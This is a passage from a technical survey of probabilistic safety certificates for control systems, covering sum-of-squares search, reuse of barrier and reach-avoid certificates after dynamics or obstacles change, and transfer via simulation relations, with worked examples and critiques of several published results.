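The assumptions behind the polynomial certificates exclude many ordinary systems. The discrete-time theorem requires a bounded region that contains every possible next state, so it doesn't cover Gaussian noise. It also excludes a car whose noise affects only its heading, because the current state then fully determines the next position. The continuous-time theorem requires noise that acts in every direction, which excludes a spring driven by a noisy force, because the noise directly changes only the velocity. A box-shaped safe set violates the smoothness assumption because it has corners. Systems that violate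 these assumptions may still have polynomial certificates, but the theorems don't guarantee them.

### What a failed search means

For polynomial systems that meet the assumptions, Xue shows that sum-of-squares (SOS) programming finds a certificate at some finite degree if the true probability exceeds the requirement. An engineer can therefore find one by repeatedly raising the degree, provided that the computer is large and precise enough. The necessary degree isn't known in advance, and the search never ends if the system doesn't meet the requirement.

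An engineer therefore can't tell from a failure at one particular degree whether the system meets the requirement. The halving system from three sections ago had a clearance of nine standard deviations, yet its certificate of degree 10 gave a lower bound of only 0.389 on its probability of success. To show that a system falls short, an engineer needs separate evidence, such as a certified upper bound on that probability.

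The experiments of Cao and colleagues include failures with quite different causes. They compared five sets of conditions for infinite-horizon reach-avoid guarantees in discrete-time stochastic systems:

- The first combines a safety certificate with a second function that falls by a fixed amount per step until the run reaches the target.
- Two are the additive and multiplicative reach-avoid supermartingales. The additive version is the one that Žikelić and colleagues trained. Both assume a region that no noise value can push the state out of, and both make the search nonconvex, because they require a decrease only where the certificate itself is below a certain level.
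- The fourth is Xue's discounted condition, which is convex once the engineer has fixed λ.
- The last uses a pair of functions instead of a discount and is convex without fixing λ. Xue and Ong proved that such a pair exists under the same assumptions as their discounted certificate.

The first set of conditions is the most restrictive because it proves that the system stays safe forever with positive probability. In the running example that probability is zero, so these conditions can't prove anything, whereas the certificate 4x² proved a reach-avoid probability of 0.75.

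The same problem explains a failure in the first benchmark, a two-variable system that has to reach a small disc without leaving the unit disc. With the first set of conditions, SOS programming couldn't prove a probability of 0.15 at degree 8, 0.5 at degree 10 or 0.65 at degree 16. No function can meet these conditions for a positive probability, because the second state variable rises by at least 0.005 per step on average everywhere in the unit disc, so every run eventually leaves.

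In the second benchmark, a predator-prey model, the template was too small. The first set of conditions failed to prove a probability of 0.6 at degree 8, but proved 0.85 at degree 10 in 2.8 seconds and 0.9 at degree 12 in 5.8 seconds. The pair of functions without a discount proved the same two probabilities at the same degrees, in 3.0 and 6.1 seconds. The noise in this model is proportional to one of the state variables and fades near the target, so a run can stay safe forever and the stricter conditions do not lower the probability that can be proved.

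Cao and colleagues also trained neural certificates on these two benchmarks, but none passed verification. They stopped after ten rounds of training and checking, and used hidden layers of four or eight units, compared with 128 in the work of Žikelić and colleagues. SOS programming found certificates for the predator-prey model, so the neural certificates failed there because of the networks or their training rather than the system.

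The third benchmark is a linear system from Žikelić and colleagues, with a fixed controller. A pair of degree-4 polynomials proved a probability of at least 0.8 in under a second. The true probability is 1, because every run reaches the target within two steps even under the largest possible noise. Cao and colleagues tested whether each method could prove a chosen probability, but did not look for the highest one it could prove. Their results therefore show which conditions are usable on these systems, but not how close the bounds can come to the true probability.

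## Reusing a certificate after the dynamics change, 2023 to 2026

Motors wear out, loads change and engineers retrain policies, so the closed loop in operation may soon differ from the one analysed in the proof. The original system is the source system, and the changed one is the target system. If both have the same state variables, an engineer can evaluate the certificate B on either. Otherwise, a simulation function must first relate their states.

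As long as the initial and unsafe sets stay the same, the engineer only has to check the expectation condition again.

### What a change costs

Let f be the closed loop of the source system and f̂ that of the target system. Suppose the source satisfies the c-martingale condition, and the change raises the expected next value of B by at most δ:

E[B(f̂(x, w))] ≤ E[B(f(x, w))] + δ for every safe x.

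The right-hand side is at most B(x) + c + δ. B is therefore a certificate for the target with the growth constant c + δ, and

P(the target stays safe for N steps) ≥ 1 − (γ + cN) − Nδ.

For stochastic systems over a finite horizon of N steps, the change lowers the bound by at most Nδ. In 2026 work on moving obstacles, Mazouz and colleagues prove a version with a separate growth constant for each step, so a disturbance that lasts only three steps lowers the bound by at most 3δ. An infinite-horizon bound can be lost altogether, because a certificate with c = 0 on the original system has c = δ on the target, which gives only a finite-horizon bound.

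In the running example, x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1w(t), suppose stronger wind raises the standard deviation of the noise from 0.1 to 0.12. The expected next value of B = x² rises by 0.0144 − 0.01 = 0.0044 at every state. The 20-step bound falls by 20 × 0.0044 = 0.088, from 0.76 to 0.672, which matches the rule.

The rule is much too pessimistic when the effect of a change varies from state to state. Suppose retraining changes the policy's output by at most 0.01. The expected next value of x² then rises by up to 0.0181, and the rule lowers the 20-step bound from 0.76 to 0.398. But the largest rise occurs near the edge of the safe set, where x² fell by an average of 0.18 per step under the old policy. Rechecking the expectation condition for the new policy gives c = 0.0105 and a bound of 0.749.

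Changing the coefficient 0.9 has a similar effect. With the coefficient a, the average growth of x² is

0.01 − (1 − a²)x².

For a = 0.95 the growth is still largest at zero, so c stays at 0.01 and the bound doesn't change, although the Nδ rule would subtract 1.85. For a = 1.02 the system pushes the state outwards, and the growth reaches 0.0504 at the edge. The bound is then 0.456 over 10 steps and gives no guarantee over 20.

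| Coefficient | x², 10 steps | x², 20 steps | x⁴, 10 steps | x⁴, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.978 | 0.958 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.956 | 0.913 |
| 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.395 | none |
| 1.02 | 0.456 | none | none | none |

The function x⁴ gave the better bound for the source system, but it tolerates less change because it is steeper near the edge. An engineer who expects the system to change may therefore prefer the certificate with the weaker bound.

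The changed system is also safer than these figures suggest. With a coefficient of at least 1 and symmetric noise, a run that has crossed 1 has at least an even chance of ending the horizon above 1, so the failure probability is at most twice the probability of ending outside the safe set. For a = 1.02, the true safety probability is then at least 0.97 over 10 steps and between 0.78 and 0.89 over 20.

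### Estimating the change from a distance

Sometimes the engineer knows only that the next states of the two systems differ by at most a distance d for every noise value. In that case, if B has Lipschitz constant L, δ is at most Ld. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line because it gets steeper without limit, but min(x², 1) meets the same conditions and has L = 2.

For any safe state, raising the coefficient from 0.9 to 1.02 changes the next state by at most 0.12. The estimate therefore adds 0.24 to the growth constant, while a direct check adds only 0.0404. With the estimate, the bound gives no guarantee after three steps, but it stays above zero for 19 steps with the direct check.

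The Lipschitz constant causes little of this loss, because the exact value of δ, 0.2304, is almost as large as the estimate. Most of the loss comes from adding two maxima that occur at different points, the largest growth in the source system at zero and the largest effect of the change at the edge. An engineer who has the new equations should therefore recheck the condition instead of bounding the difference.

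Capping also improves the direct check, because values above 1 count only as 1 in the average. For a = 1.02, numerical integration with min(x², 1) gives c ≈ 0.033. The bound rises to about 0.63 for 10 steps and 0.30 for 20.

### Certificates with a margin

A reach-avoid certificate has to fall by at least ε on average at every step before the system reaches the target set. If a change in the dynamics raises the certificate's expected next value by less than ε, the certificate still falls on average and proves the same infinite-horizon reach-avoid probability for the target system.

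For the running example with the target set |x| ≤ 0.4, the certificate 4x² proved a probability of 0.75 with ε = 0.0816. With a coefficient of 0.95, the certificate still falls by at least 0.0224 per step, so the probability of 0.75 holds. Only the limit on the average number of steps changes, rising from 12 to 45. The certificate remains valid for every coefficient from 0.9 to about 0.968.

Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, train neural certificates to have such a margin. Their systems are deterministic except for a perturbation that can move each next state by up to a distance d. The certificate V must fall by at least a fixed amount for every next state the perturbation can produce. This gives a non-probabilistic, infinite-horizon guarantee that every run reaches the target set without first entering the unsafe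 set, under any such perturbations.

If V has Lipschitz constant L and falls by ε per step without perturbations, it still falls by at least ε − Ld per step under perturbations of size at most d. The certificate therefore remains valid for every d below ε/L.

Without noise, the running example is x(t+1) = 0.9x(t), with the same target set. The certificate V = |x| falls by at least 0.04 per step and has Lipschitz constant L = 1, so it tolerates perturbations below 0.04. The certificate V = 4x² falls by at least 0.1216 per step but has L = 8 on the safe set, so it tolerates only perturbations below 0.0152.

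This formula gives at most 0.04 for any certificate. V can't fall by more than L times the distance the system moves, so ε/L is at most the length of the shortest step outside the target set, which is the step from 0.4 to 0.36. A perturbation larger than 0.04 could cancel that step.

Wang and colleagues compare three ways of training for robustness. The first searches for the worst perturbation around each training sample but can miss it. The second adds Ld to the required fall at each sample, which covers every perturbation at the samples but not at the states between them. The third penalizes an upper bound on L itself, so that a verified certificate has a known tolerance everywhere. In tests on an inverted pendulum and a docking task, robust training raised the certified tolerance by a factor of up to 4.6. Under strong perturbations, success rates were up to 2.4 times those of the baseline.

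They describe their study as the first on neural certificates with a provable guarantee of this kind. *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient* (2021) had already studied how to learn stability certificates under perturbed dynamics. Its guarantees are statistical, and it assumes that the system's trajectories converge towards each other exponentially fast.

None of this covers normally distributed noise, which eventually exceeds any fixed d. For such noise, the margin has to apply to averages, as in the example with 4x².

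### Retraining the certificate under the same controller

If the old certificate fails on the target system, it may still be a good starting point for a new one. Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023), in *Transfer Learning for Barrier Certificates*, keep the controller and train a new neural certificate for the target system. They consider deterministic systems and aim to guarantee safety over an infinite horizon.

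One method trains a generator and a discriminator against each other. The generator produces the new certificate, and the discriminator takes single certificate values and classifies each as coming from the old certificate or the new one. The generator is trained to produce values that resemble those of the old certificate. Once the new certificate meets the conditions on the initial and unsafe states, training concentrates on the states where its value doesn't fall as required.

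The source system in the main test is an inverted pendulum with mass 1 and length 1. Training a certificate from scratch took about 50 minutes on average. The table shows how long retraining took for other pendulums.

| Mass | Length | Iterations | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.05 | 600 | 7 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 2,458 | 19 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 3,689 | 25 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 7,000 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | no result | no result |

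For an electric motor with 50% more resistance and 10% higher values for its other physical constants, retraining took 5 minutes instead of 35.

Nadali and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table that the old controller no longer works for that pendulum. A failed search can't prove this, but it is physically plausible. The torque needed to hold a tilted pendulum against gravity is proportional to mass times length, which is 2.25 times as large for the last pendulum as for the source. A controller can't keep the new pendulum upright if its maximum torque is less than 2.25 times what the source pendulum required.

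To extend the proof from grid points to all states, they use the validity condition

Lr + η ≤ 0,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of B and r is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point. The number η is negative. At the grid points, B must be at most η on the initial set, be greater than −η on the unsafe set, and fall by at least |η| at each step.

A margin of Lr is large enough for the initial and unsafe conditions, but the decrease condition needs a margin of L(L_f + 1)r, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop. This larger margin follows from the grid argument of Žikelić and colleagues.

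For the pendulum, the reported values are L = 1.9, r = 0.001 and η = −0.002, so the printed condition narrowly holds. But L_f is at least 1.01, because the next angle is the current angle plus 0.01 times the speed. The required margin is therefore at least 0.0038, almost twice the available 0.002.

A finer grid can't fix this. If the corrected condition held with any margin, B would fall by a fixed amount at every state. Under the theory's assumptions, runs stay in a bounded state set, where a continuous function can't keep falling forever. L is also only estimated from sampled slopes, and Nadali and colleagues treat the error as negligible. Their experiments show that retraining can save time, but the proofs of safety are incomplete.

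### Adapting the controller with an inverse dynamics model

The alternative is to keep the certificate and change the controller. *Transfer of Safety Controllers Through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model* (Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2024) does this for deterministic systems. It trains an inverse dynamics model, a neural network that takes the current state and a desired next state and returns the control input that leads from one to the other. If the target system can reach the same next state as the source system would have, the old certificate applies unchanged.

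Suppose the motor in the running example weakens, so that the system becomes x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5u(t) + 0.1w(t). The old policy u = −0.1x would give the coefficient 0.95. The inverse model doubles the input to −0.2x, which restores the coefficient to 0.9. In this stochastic case, the finite-horizon bounds also still hold because the noise hasn't changed. If the network's errors move the next state by at most 0.01, the calculation for the retrained policy applies and the 20-step bound is 0.749.

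The approach fails if the target system can't reach the desired next state, for example because the weakened motor can't deliver twice the input. Safety also doesn't require matching the source system exactly, since any input that satisfies the certificate's condition is good enough. Nadali and colleagues therefore turn the source certificate's conditions into training signals for the new controller, instead of training the inverse model first and looking for a certificate afterwards.

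Their validity condition has the form

L_B(Lε/2 + E) ≤ η.

The test for reusing a certificate B accounts for the difference between the two systems at grid points and for how much that difference can change between grid points. On a grid with spacing ε, every state is within ε/2 of a grid point. If the next states of the two systems differ by at most E at the grid points, and L limits how fast this difference can change, they differ by at most Lε/2 + E everywhere. The resulting difference in B is at most L_B(Lε/2 + E), where L_B is the Lipschitz constant of B. The certificate still works if this bound is no more than η, the amount by which B falls per step in the source system.

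They illustrate the method with three case studies. However, as in their earlier work, their definition requires B to decrease by η at every state in a bounded set, which is impossible for positive η. A sound version requires this decrease only near the boundary of the safe region, where B is close to zero.

### Unknown dynamics in a known region

After a spill on a warehouse floor, a robot's operators may know which part of the floor is wet but not how the robot will move there. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) shows what an old certificate still proves in such a case. For discrete-time stochastic systems, it gives an infinite-horizon reach-avoid probability. The method requires knowing where the dynamics changed, which can't be learned from an alarm raised by the monitor of Cao and colleagues.

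Suppose a reach-avoid certificate C proves the probability ρ for the source system. Let R be the region where the dynamics may have changed, and let inf C be the lowest value of C in R (strictly, the largest number that is never above C there). If inf C is at least 1, the certificate proves the probability

min(ρ, 1 − 1/inf C)

for every system that follows the old dynamics outside R. If inf C is below 1, it proves nothing.

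The proof counts every run that enters R as a failure, so the dynamics inside don't matter.

1. A run starts with C at most 1 and follows the old dynamics until it enters R.
2. To fail, it has to enter R, where C is at least inf C, or the unsafe set, where C is at least 1/(1 − ρ). Either way, C must reach the smaller of these two levels.
3. By Ville's inequality, the probability of this is at most the larger of 1/inf C and 1 − ρ.
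4. All other runs reach the target set safely, because C keeps falling by at least ε per step on average.

Since a single level covers both kinds of failure, the two risks don't add up.

In the running example with C = 4x² and ρ = 0.75, suppose the dynamics are unknown wherever |x| is 0.8 or more. The lowest value of C in that region is 2.56, so the proven probability falls to 1 − 1/2.56 ≈ 0.61. With C = 16x⁴, it falls from 0.9375 to 0.847. If the unknown region begins at 0.5, the edge of the initial set, the lowest value of C there is 1 for either certificate, and the proven probability is zero.

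Lutz and colleagues prove that this formula is exact for a fixed certificate. A certificate that has to cover every possible change must cover the case where the robot stops when it enters R. C then stays constant there, so the decrease condition fails unless C is already at or above the failure level. For a new probability ρ′ this level is 1/(1 − ρ′), so inf C must be at least that large, which gives ρ′ ≤ 1 − 1/inf C.

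If R overlaps the target set, the lowest value should be taken only over the part of R outside that set, because a run ends when it reaches the target and C doesn't have to fall there. Including the rest of R is safe, but it can make the result needlessly low.

Exactness also doesn't establish what other certificates could prove or what the true probability is. In the main example, a robot moves between two adjacent rooms of a nine-room warehouse, and the certificate proves a success probability of at least 0.88. When the floor of a third room becomes unreliable, this bound drops to 0.70. The robot's route doesn't go through that room, so its real chance of success may be unchanged. The bound drops because C is as low as about 3.3 in part of the room, while proving 0.88 requires about 8.3.

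### What reuse saves

Finding the exact lowest value of a neural certificate takes a lot of computation, so Lutz and colleagues divide R into small boxes and use interval bound propagation to compute lower and upper bounds on that value. The lower bound gives a probability that is guaranteed to be valid. The upper bound shows the most that a finer division could achieve, which helps in judging whether refining is worth the time.

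Lutz and colleagues tested the method on 63 combinations of a navigation task and a changed room, and compared it with training new certificates that treat the changed room as unsafe. Training from scratch took 919 seconds on average, and training that started from the old certificate took about a tenth of that. Reuse needs no training, and they report that it reduces the computation for recertification by three orders of magnitude.

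How well reuse works depends on the old certificate. For two of the nine tasks, the certificate was below the failure level only in the starting room and the target room. On those two tasks, reuse gave an average probability of 0.65, compared with 0.64 for retraining from the old certificate and 0.53 for starting from scratch. For the other tasks, the old certificate was needlessly low in rooms that the robot never visits, so retraining from it could raise those values and prove more.

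Reuse works best when the robot has several routes. In the warehouse, each step from one room to the next has its own policy and certificate, and multiplying the probabilities along a route gives a bound for the whole journey. After the spill, the bound for the original route dropped to zero because it crosses the wet room. A shortest-path search over the updated probabilities found another route, with a bound of

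0.88 × 0.84 × 0.75 × 0.62 ≈ 0.34.

The table shows the average bound for the whole journey, depending on which room changed.

| Method | Room next to the target | Other rooms | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse without training | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Retraining from the old certificate | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Training from scratch | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

When the changed room was next to the target, reuse did much worse than retraining from the old certificate. Every route ends with one of two steps into the target room, and the certificates for both steps were low in the changed room.

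### One certificate for a family of systems

If engineers can specify the possible changes in advance, they can prove safety for all of them together. Mallik and Žikelić treat the unknown parameters of a stochastic system, such as a failure rate, as extra state variables that stay constant during a run. An ordinary certificate for this larger system covers every parameter value in the chosen range, over an infinite horizon.

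The same idea works for finite-horizon bounds. In the running example, if the coefficient a is a parameter, the growth of x² is at most 0.01 for every a between −1 and 1, so a single certificate proves a 20-step safety probability of at least 0.76 for the whole family. Because this B doesn't depend on a, the bound holds even if a varies within that range during the run. A certificate can also depend on the parameters, but the proof then requires them to stay constant.

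The policy can also depend on the parameters. Mallik and Žikelić compute it as a formula into which the engineer inserts the actual values, so the engineer has to measure them before the system starts. If they can't be measured by then, the search must cover only policies that work for all values.

Some parameter values may allow no successful policy. In the running example, a walker starts between 2 and 3 and has to reach 90 with probability 0.9. Its average step is a + u₁ − u₂/4, where the input a can be at most 0.6 and both parameters lie between −1 and 1. If u₁ = −1, the average step is negative for every allowed a and u₂, so success is extremely unlikely. For such cases, the algorithm divides the parameter range into a part where some policy succeeds and a part where none does, and it can leave a small remainder undecided.

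The price is a larger search. With two state variables, adding two parameters gives a degree-four polynomial 70 coefficients instead of 15.

### New obstacles

A change can also affect the unsafe set and leave the dynamics as they were. Suppose a new obstacle appears, and the lowest value of B on it is m, with 0 < m < 1. Dividing B by m makes it at least 1 on the obstacle, and both γ and c grow by the same factor. For stochastic systems the finite-horizon bound becomes

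1 − (γ + cN)/m.

If the unsafe set in the running example grows from |x| ≥ 1 to |x| ≥ 0.8, the 20-step bound falls from 0.76 to 0.625 with B = x² and from 0.958 to 0.898 with B = x⁴. If the obstacle lies where B is low, as on the robot's usual route, rescaling B gives no guarantee, and the policy may have to change.

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, draw a box around the obstacle, keep the old policy and certificate outside it, and find a local policy and certificate for the inside. Their systems are deterministic, and the guarantee covers an infinite horizon.

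The local certificate must be at most zero wherever a run can enter the box and positive on the obstacle. It must also satisfy

B(f(x)) ≤ λB(x)

for some λ between 0 and 1, where f is the local closed loop. With λ below 1, a state where B is negative has room to spare even if the system rests there. This avoids the problem in the work of Nadali and colleagues.

Lv and colleagues also compute the states at which runs cross the edge of the box and require that the combined certificate, with its local part scaled by a constant, doesn't rise at any crossing. Safety alone would only require the old certificate to be at most zero wherever a run returns to the old region, since the local certificate is already at most zero wherever a run enters the box.

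The repair proceeds in stages and stops as soon as one succeeds:

1. Keep the policy and all but the last layer of an existing certificate. The conditions are linear in that layer's weights, so a linear program can find them. Lipschitz margins extend the result from grid points to the whole box.
2. If no weights work, adjust the policy step by step to reduce the violations, and solve the linear program again after each adjustment.
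3. If this also fails, train a new policy and a new certificate for the box.

They tested the repair on four control tasks with five new obstacles each. For the first obstacle, retraining everything succeeded on three of the tasks and took 1,114 to 1,516 seconds, while the repair took 50 to 322 seconds. Their reported average speed-up of 17.3 matches the mean of these three cases, whose speed-ups range from 3.5 to 26. On the fourth task, the pendulum, retraining hit its two-hour limit, while the repair took 932 seconds. For the second and third obstacles, retraining failed on every task, while each repair took 11 to 86 seconds.

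These later repairs reused a local certificate from an earlier repair. On the mountain car and the pendulum, the first two stages failed for all three listed obstacles when they started from the original certificate, which covers the whole state space. After local training for the first obstacle, the resulting certificate needed only new last-layer weights to handle the later obstacles. The local certificate was therefore a better template for the later obstacles than the original.

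The size of the box also matters. On the same two tasks, a box at 60% of the default size left too little room, and the first two stages failed. They also failed at 140%, where the box needed local training that took 403 seconds for the car and 863 seconds for the pendulum.

The repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward on average than the original ones after five obstacles. The alternative is a shield, which checks each action as the system runs and replaces unsafe ones. On one task with three obstacles, a shield intervened 1,354 times in 200 runs and took 573 seconds in total, compared with 96 seconds for the repair. A shield may still be better for an obstacle that soon disappears.

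### Moving obstacles

If an obstacle moves, the unsafe set changes at every step. Mazouz and colleagues give two finite-horizon methods for stochastic systems. One adds the obstacle's position to the state, so that collisions become a fixed unsafe set in a larger space and the usual certificate applies. This method also works for obstacles that move randomly, but it increases the number of variables. Two state variables and two obstacles in the plane give six variables, and a polynomial of degree six has 33 times as many coefficients in six variables as in two.

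The other method uses a separate function B_i for each number i of remaining steps. It requires

E[B_{i−1}(f(x, w))] ≤ B_i(x) + β_i for every safe x,

and each function must be at least 1 on the unsafe set at its own time. If B_N is at most γ on the initial set, the safety probability over N steps is at least 1 − γ − (β₁ + … + β_N). As with a single certificate, SOS programming can do the search, and it finds all the functions together. A horizon of 10 requires 11 functions, which have 165 coefficients in total for degree four and two variables.

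The printed theorem pairs B_i with the obstacle's position at time i. Since i counts the remaining steps, this describes an obstacle that travels its path backwards. B_i should instead be paired with the position at time N − i, and with this correction the proof works.

The experiments compare both methods on several systems. For an oscillator with one moving obstacle and a horizon of 10, the reported bound is 0.22 with a single certificate and 0.81 with separate functions. Neither bound can be correct for the printed equations. From the permitted start (5, 5), the second coordinate moves to about −7.5 in one step, which is outside the safe box's limit of −7. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.02, so failure is practically certain.

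A simpler test without obstacles has the same kind of problem. It uses the running example with the coefficient 1.05 and initial states between −0.1 and 0.1. If the stated 0.01 is the variance of the noise, a run from 0.1 has about a 22% chance of being outside the safe set after 20 steps. The true safety probability is then at most about 0.78, but the reported lower bounds are higher: 0.82 with a single certificate and 0.90 with separate functions.

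## Carrying a certificate to a system with different states, 2006 to 2026

Engineers often prove safety for a simplified model, the source, and then have to control a more complicated system, the target. The model may describe a vehicle by its position and heading, while the real vehicle's motion also depends on its speed and steering angle. A certificate B for the model takes three numbers, but the target's state has five, so we can't recheck the expectation condition or apply the Nδ rule. The two systems still share an output, such as position on the road, and safety often depends on that output alone. If the target's output stays close to the source's, and the source's output stays far enough from the unsafe region, the target is safe too.

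### Simulation functions and interfaces

Antoine Girard and George Pappas developed this idea for deterministic systems. Their *Hierarchical Control using Approximate Simulation Relations* (2006) designs a controller for a simple approximation of a system and then lifts it to the complex system. *Approximate hierarchies of linear control systems* (2008) shows how to compute the necessary functions for linear systems that feedback can stabilize. Later work builds on their journal article, *Hierarchical control system design using approximate simulation* (2009).

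Let x and y be the state and output of the target, and x̂ and ŷ those of the source. A simulation function V assigns a nonnegative number to each pair of states such that

- α(‖y − ŷ‖) ≤ V(x, x̂), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0;
- for every source input û there is a target input u with which V does not rise in the next step.

The interface is the rule that computes this u from x, x̂ and û. It resembles the inverse dynamics model of the previous section, but it only has to keep the outputs close. In a deterministic system, V never increases, so α(‖y − ŷ‖) stays at or below the initial value of V over an infinite horizon.

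Take the running example before its policy as the source, first without noise: x̂(t+1) = x̂(t) + û(t). The target is a cart that carries half of each movement over into the next step. Its state consists of its position p and the carried-over movement q:

p(t+1) = p(t) + q(t) + u(t),
q(t+1) = 0.5(q(t) + u(t)).

The interface u = û − q − 0.5(p − x̂) cancels the carried-over movement and corrects half of the gap between the two positions. The gap p − x̂ therefore halves at every step, and V = |p − x̂| is a simulation function. A cart that starts 0.1 away from the source stays within 0.1 of it forever, whatever policy controls the source.

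In *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations*, Nadali, Zhong and colleagues (2024) learn such a relation from simulators of two deterministic systems, without using the systems' equations. One neural network represents the relation and another represents the interface. Related states must have outputs within ε of each other, and for every source input the interface must keep the next pair of states related. Training checks these conditions at grid points, and Lipschitz margins extend them to the states in between. The resulting guarantee holds over an infinite horizon and does not depend on the task.

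Their definition requires every initial state of the source system to be related to some initial state of the target. A safety proof for the target also requires every initial state of the target to be related to some initial state of the source. Otherwise the target may start in a state that the relation doesn't cover.

### Keeping noisy systems close

Kurtz, Wensing and Lin (2020), in *Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Linear Systems under Disturbances*, point out that the standard theory leaves out external disturbances, and they extend it to disturbed linear systems. For random disturbances, the natural change is to require that V not rise on average:

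E[V(x(t+1), x̂(t+1)) | x(t), x̂(t), u(t), û(t)] ≤ V(x(t), x̂(t)).

Finding such a V can be hard. *Symbolic control of stochastic systems via approximately bisimilar finite abstractions* (2013) notes that an earlier continuous-time definition requires solving a game, which is difficult even for linear systems with a control input.

Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani (2025), in *Stochastic Neural Simulation Relations for Control Transfer*, train V and the interface as neural networks for discrete-time stochastic systems. They prove closeness over an infinite horizon with Ville's inequality:

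1. Run both systems together, with the interface choosing the target's input. By the condition above, V is a nonnegative supermartingale along the joint run.
2. If the outputs are ever ε or more apart, V is at least α(ε) at that moment.
3. By Ville's inequality, the probability of this is at most V(x(0), x̂(0))/α(ε).

If V can grow by an average of c_V per step, the same argument gives a finite-horizon bound of (V(x(0), x̂(0)) + c_V N)/α(ε). The definition in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) also includes nonnegative constants that allow some growth.

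Most noisy systems need this allowance. On a closed and bounded set of state pairs, a continuous V has a smallest value. From a pair with that value, V can't fall and isn't allowed to rise on average, so with probability 1 it keeps that value forever and the outputs stay within a fixed distance of each other. Independent normal noise on the two outputs rules this out, because it eventually drives them any distance apart. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) makes the related point that, when one random system approximates another, a limit on the error in one step does not generally extend to an infinite horizon.

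Now add noise to the example, 0.1w to the cart's position and 0.1ŵ to the source. The gap e = p − x̂ follows

e(t+1) = 0.5e(t) + 0.1(w(t) − ŵ(t)).

With independent normal noise, V = e⁴ grows by at most 0.00144 per step on average. If the gap starts at zero, the probability that it reaches 0.6 within 20 steps is at most 20 × 0.00144/0.6⁴ ≈ 0.22.

But the source is only simulated in the controller's computer, so its noise doesn't have to be independent of the cart's. After each step, the controller can compare the cart's position with where it would have been without noise. The difference is 0.1w, and the controller can use the same w in the simulated source. The source's noise still has the correct distribution, and the noise terms cancel. The gap then halves at every step with certainty, as it did without noise. This requires an exact model of the cart and an accurate measurement of its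 position.

### The transferred bound

Closeness does not make the target safe unless the source is safe too. Suppose the unsafe set is a set of outputs, and enlarge it by adding every output within ε of it. If the target enters the original unsafe set, then at that moment either the source is in the enlarged set or the two outputs are more than ε apart. Therefore

P(target enters the unsafe set) ≤ P(source enters the enlarged unsafe set) + P(outputs are ever more than ε apart).

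This holds for finite and infinite horizons, provided that all three probabilities use the same one. The two events need not be independent. A barrier certificate for the source limits the first term on the right, and the simulation function limits the second. For a finite horizon, if B is at most γ on the source's initial set and at least 1 on the enlarged unsafe set, and grows by at most c per step, then

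P(target stays safe for N steps) ≥ 1 − (γ + cN) − (V(x(0), x̂(0)) + c_V N)/α(ε).

*Compositional Abstractions of Interconnected Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) proposed combining a probabilistic bound on the difference between two systems' outputs with a safety analysis of the simpler system.

A larger ε makes separation less likely but brings the unsafe set closer to the source. Suppose the cart must stay between −1 and 1, the source uses the policy û = −0.1x̂ from the running example, and the cart and the source start 0.1 apart. With shared noise the gap never exceeds 0.1, so the source must avoid |x̂| ≥ 0.9. The certificate x⁴ is at least 0.6561 there. Dividing the certificate by this value raises the upper bound on the source's 20-step failure probability from 0.042 to 0.064, so the cart stays safe for 20 steps with probability at least 0.936.

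The transfer fails when the cart and the source have independent noise, because the noise drives their states apart. At ε = 0.6 the separation term is 0.22, and the source has to avoid |x̂| ≥ 0.4. Its state has a long-run standard deviation of about 0.23, so it is in that region about 8% of the time. A smaller ε makes the region easier to avoid but raises the separation term. The bound therefore gives no guarantee, even though the cart and the source can each be very safe.

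### From a three-variable to a five-variable vehicle

The main experiment of Nadali and colleagues transfers a controller from a vehicle model with a position and a heading to a car whose state also includes speed and steering angle. The controller sets the speed directly in the source model but can only accelerate and turn the wheels in the target. SCOTS, a tool that divides the state space into cells, found a source controller that reaches a goal and avoids obstacles, but it couldn't handle the five-variable car.

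They use ln(1 + s) for α, where s is the distance between the outputs. They report, with 99% confidence, that if the two positions start within 0.1 of each other, the distance between them stays within 1 forever with probability at least 0.9287. The distance exceeded 1 in 52 of 10,000 simulated runs of 300 steps each.

The simulations are consistent with the claim but can't confirm it. Their exceedance rate of 0.52% is far below the permitted 7.13%, but they cover only 75 seconds of driving. If separations continued at the same pace, the exceedance rate would pass 7.13% after about 4,300 steps, or 18 minutes.

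The figure of 0.9287 is also for a distance of about 1.72, rather than 1. Nadali and colleagues set α(ε) = 1, and their theorem gives the distance as α(ε), but the proof shows that it is ε = e¹ − 1 ≈ 1.72. For a distance of 1, the same starting value of V gives only 0.897. Even this is too high for starts that are 0.1 apart, because V must then be at least ln 1.1 ≈ 0.095, so the bound can be at most 1 − 0.095/0.693 ≈ 0.86.

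A direct calculation shows that no bound of this kind can hold for all permitted starts. The car may start at a speed of −1, with its heading variable at 1 and its wheels straight, and its speed can change by at most 0.25 per step. The source may start at the same position and immediately drive forward along the first axis at 0.9. Under the printed equations, which contain no noise, the two positions are then at least 1.14 apart after three steps and 1.80 apart after six, whatever the interface does. The simulated runs can't have included many starts like this.

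The experiment doesn't produce a transferred safety probability either. SCOTS designed the source controller for a model without noise, so the probability that the noisy source enters the enlarged obstacles is unknown. Enlarging every obstacle by 1 on each side also takes up much of the 10 by 10 workspace.

### What the sampling proof establishes

The 99% confidence comes from a separate argument, because Nadali and colleagues estimate the average of V from samples. At each grid point they draw N noise values for the target and N̂ for the source, and average V over all N × N̂ combinations. This average must be below the current value of V by at least η + δ, where η covers the states between grid points and δ the sampling error. If M limits the variance of V at the next pair of states, they use Chebyshev's inequality to limit the probability of an error above δ to

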